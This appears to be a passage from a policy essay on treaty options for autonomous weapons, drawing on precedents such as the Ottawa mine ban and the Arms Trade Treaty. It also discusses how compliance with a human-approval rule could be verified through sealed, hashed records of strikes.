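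In 2011, supporters of a strict rule already had a ban, which a weaker protocol might have undermined. No such treaty exists for autonomous weapons, so supporters of a strict rule on them would lose less from a weak protocol. But it would be the first treaty on the subject, and governments could cite it for decades as proof that supervision or careful planning was enough. A clause stating that the protocol authorises no weapon and leaves stricter national rules untouched would reduce that risk but not remove it.

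The Ottawa treaty is the main evidence for going ahead without the leading powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's secretariat. The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which never joined. For decades the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred no banned types until it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

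That influence has weakened. The Pentagon loosened American policy in December 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, the last on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They are the five European Union members that border Russia, which never joined the treaty. The treaty's terms bar Ukraine from withdrawing while it is at war. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty, but the other parties said it had no right to. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026)).

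The five departures, out of 166 parties, suggest that a strict treaty is weakest where a party borders a state that has not joined, though they do not amount to a collapse. An approval rule would face the same difficulty along the same border, and leaving it would be quicker. Finland, Lithuania and Poland must build up mine production, which takes time and is visible to others, whereas an army could remove an approval step from its drones with an overnight software update. That might make a cautious government more willing to join such a rule, but its neighbours would trust the rule less.

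Stigma might also be less effective against weapons that strike without human approval than it was against landmines. People recognise a landmine, and photographs of its victims helped the Ottawa campaign a great deal, but photographs of a drone strike's victims would not show whether a person had approved the strike.

### Taking the talks elsewhere

The Ottawa process began after the CCW had failed to ban mines in May 1996. In October, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban, although only about 50 had declared support for one. Austria wrote the drafts. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes two rules that kept the final conference from weakening the text. Delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and only states that had endorsed the aim of a complete ban could vote. The conference then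 refused one state's proposal to allow mines in "exceptional circumstances". It also refused an American exception for Korea, and the United States did not join the treaty.

Norway followed the same course on cluster munitions. It announced its own process on 17 November 2006, the last day of a CCW review conference. The American delegation called this "not healthy for the CCW". Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* reports that in 2007 the United States, reacting to Norway's talks, dropped its opposition and asked for a CCW mandate. Starting a rival process can therefore lead a reluctant power to negotiate. Norway's process also gave the ban's supporters a higher standard, and in 2011 they refused the weaker text that the United States offered.

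When consensus fails, states can also take a treaty to the General Assembly for a vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on exports of conventional weapons, was also negotiated by consensus. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement after the United States and others asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second conference, on 28 March 2013. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia, China and India abstained. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

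Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try something similar if one or two states blocked a finished text in 2028. They would first need a General Assembly resolution, because the CCW is a separate treaty. It would also be harder than with the Arms Trade Treaty, because the three states that blocked that treaty were isolated and a large majority wanted that exact text. A GGE text would contain concessions to the United States, Russia and Israel, and if those states then stayed out, the others would have weakened their treaty for nothing. A new negotiation under Ottawa's rules would make more sense if the aim was a strict approval rule.

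Stop Killer Robots has urged states that value international law to go ahead with a treaty even if others will not join. On mines, by contrast, the Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* urged the United States to reject the Ottawa process and pursue "reasonable arms control through serious diplomacy". Some evidence supports each position. Treaties made outside the CCW changed what more than a hundred governments do, while the CCW's own protocols bind the armies that fight most often, though usually to weaker restrictions.

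### How little existing rules are checked

The CCW's protocols leave compliance largely to the states. In 1995 ten states wanted Protocol IV to ban the production of blinding lasers, but four objected that this would need verification, and the negotiators left the production ban out. Austria proposed a short article under which parties would consult one another about problems. India supported it strongly, but the delegates ran out of time, so the protocol has no article on compliance.

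The other protocols do not go much further. Before the 1996 talks on mines, the American government wanted "an effective mechanism to verify compliance", according to a report of the U.S. Congress. The amended protocol instead requires parties to report each year, meet to discuss problems and punish serious violations under their own law. In 2006 the CCW's parties added a pool of experts to help states that ask for advice on compliance, but the CCW still has no inspectors with the power to demand access.

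During the Ottawa process to ban anti-personnel mines, governments argued at length about how to check compliance. Some wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought detailed verification was unnecessary in a humanitarian treaty and feared that it might discourage states from joining. The ICRC suggested that an independent body investigate credible reports of mine use, but urged governments not to let disagreement over verification delay the ban. Governments settled on annual reports and fact-finding missions, and a network of campaign groups took on much of the monitoring.

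In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, X-ray-invisible fragments and blinding lasers without any verification. This is encouraging, but these are easy cases. The weapons had little value, and burned retinas are evidence that someone violated the laser ban. An inspector can also take a laser apart and measure its beam. But examining a drone's wreckage or its victims would not show whether someone approved the attack.

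### Checking for approval after an attack

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly simple to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounts. But *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) acknowledges that around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up. Inspecting the software would not help much either, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and an owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. An American national commission on AI concluded that limits on AI-enabled weapons were "currently technically unverifiable", though it wanted research into ways to verify them.

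Gubrud and Altmann propose checking the attack instead of the weapon. If an operator approves a drone strike on a lorry, their system would work roughly like this:

1. The operator's console records what the screen showed, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software calculates a *hash* of the record, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
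3. A sealed device stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
4. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which records when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot, and the presence of the code shows that the drone and console were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits. The army keeps the recordings.
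6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of some attacks, calculates their hashes again and compares them with the stored codes.

The organisation could choose which attacks to inspect at random or because something looked odd. Altmann's examples of odd behaviour are a reaction too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than the army could have operators for. If one attack in twenty lacked genuine approval and the inspectors could recognise this from the recording, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such attack about 92 percent of the time.

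Recording would add little technical work, because armed forces already record most remotely controlled attacks. The recordings would show how long the operator looked at the screen and what was on it, so an investigator could detect approvals given without real review.

### Faked records and secrecy

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the recording since the device stored the original hash, but not that the recording was genuine. An army could let software choose the targets and send the approvals while the console recorded an actor or a computer-generated video of an operator. It would have to produce the fake before the device stored the hash, which is much harder than editing a file a year later but will probably become easier as video generation improves. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

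An army could also leave some drones off the register, even though every remotely operated weapon would need to be registered and carry a glass box. A workshop near the front can assemble a drone in an afternoon. Inspectors might compare the number of drones an army buys with the number of codes it submits, but crashes and jamming destroy so many drones in Ukraine that the two figures would never match.

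Jamming also makes compliance harder to check. Altmann proposes that drones that explode on impact send their information to the console just before the attack. A Ukrainian drone cannot do that if jamming has cut its link for the last 500 metres. The console would still hold proof that the pilot had marked a lorry, but not that the drone hit that lorry. A treaty would have to accept this gap or ban attacks that continue after the link fails, and Ukraine would hardly agree to such a ban.

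Secrecy is probably the largest obstacle, because recordings show how good an army's sensors are and how its crews work. The proposal would therefore let the army keep them until they no longer matter to the fighting, which Altmann expects to take months and seldom much more than a year. American and Israeli secrecy about targeting suggests that some governments would still refuse to hand them over. The treaty organisation could report a refusal, and other states could judge it for themselves, but a missing recording would not prove a violation.

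Gubrud and Altmann also set a very strict standard for the approval. The commander would need enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment or even on data a machine had processed. Hardly any modern air force could meet this standard. The records would work equally well with a looser one, so states could adopt the system without this requirement.

### Legal reviews and exchanges of practice

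Less intrusive measures could begin sooner. For example, parties to Additional Protocol I must already review whether a new weapon is lawful. A reviewer can check that a drone waits for approval, that the display gives the operator enough information to make a real decision, and that an ordinary update cannot remove the approval step. But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and most states publish little or nothing about their reviews. Reviews also examine what the weapon can do, so they cannot show how its crew handles approval in a particular operation.

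States could also exchange information. European agreements on conventional forces have long required states to share photographs and basic data on tanks and other equipment, and Altmann suggests doing the same for remotely controlled weapons. Governments could include their approval rules and how often reviewers reject targets. Nobody could confirm the figures independently, but a government that reported false ones would be embarrassed if an officer leaked the real ones.

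Altmann would also let states use sealed records before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm that a recording was genuine when a government chose to release it. Such a record could have largely settled the argument about the Kargu-2 in Libya. Governments that do keep people in control have some reason to want this protection against false accusations.

### Whether to wait for verification

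Altmann argues that arms control needs verification because one side could gain a fatal advantage by cheating, and even honest governments will cheat if they expect others to. In the United States, treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and doubts about verification helped defeat the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1999. Altmann adds that opponents sometimes use such doubts as a pretext for rejecting a treaty.

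The ICRC's view from 1997 suits humanitarian rules better, because a government that checks its targets protects civilians whether or not its enemy does the same. An approval rule is only partly humanitarian, and how much verification it needs depends on what an army could gain by breaking it. For a planned strike on a building, skipping the approval saves perhaps an hour, so states could reasonably agree a rule with no more checking than Protocol IV has. In a battle between swarms of drones, the side that secretly removed its operators might win, and few governments would rely on a promise not to do so.

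The lack of inspectors is therefore a poor reason to refuse any rule, and the CCW would have no protocols if its parties had insisted on inspectors. But postponing the question of inspections carries a risk, because states may never return to it. In 1995, supporters of a ban on producing blinding lasers got the conference to note in its report that states might return to the subject, and more than thirty years later Protocol IV still has no such ban. If negotiators leave out inspections, they could at least require armies to keep sealed records from the start, because inspectors appointed under a later agreement could not recover records that were never made.
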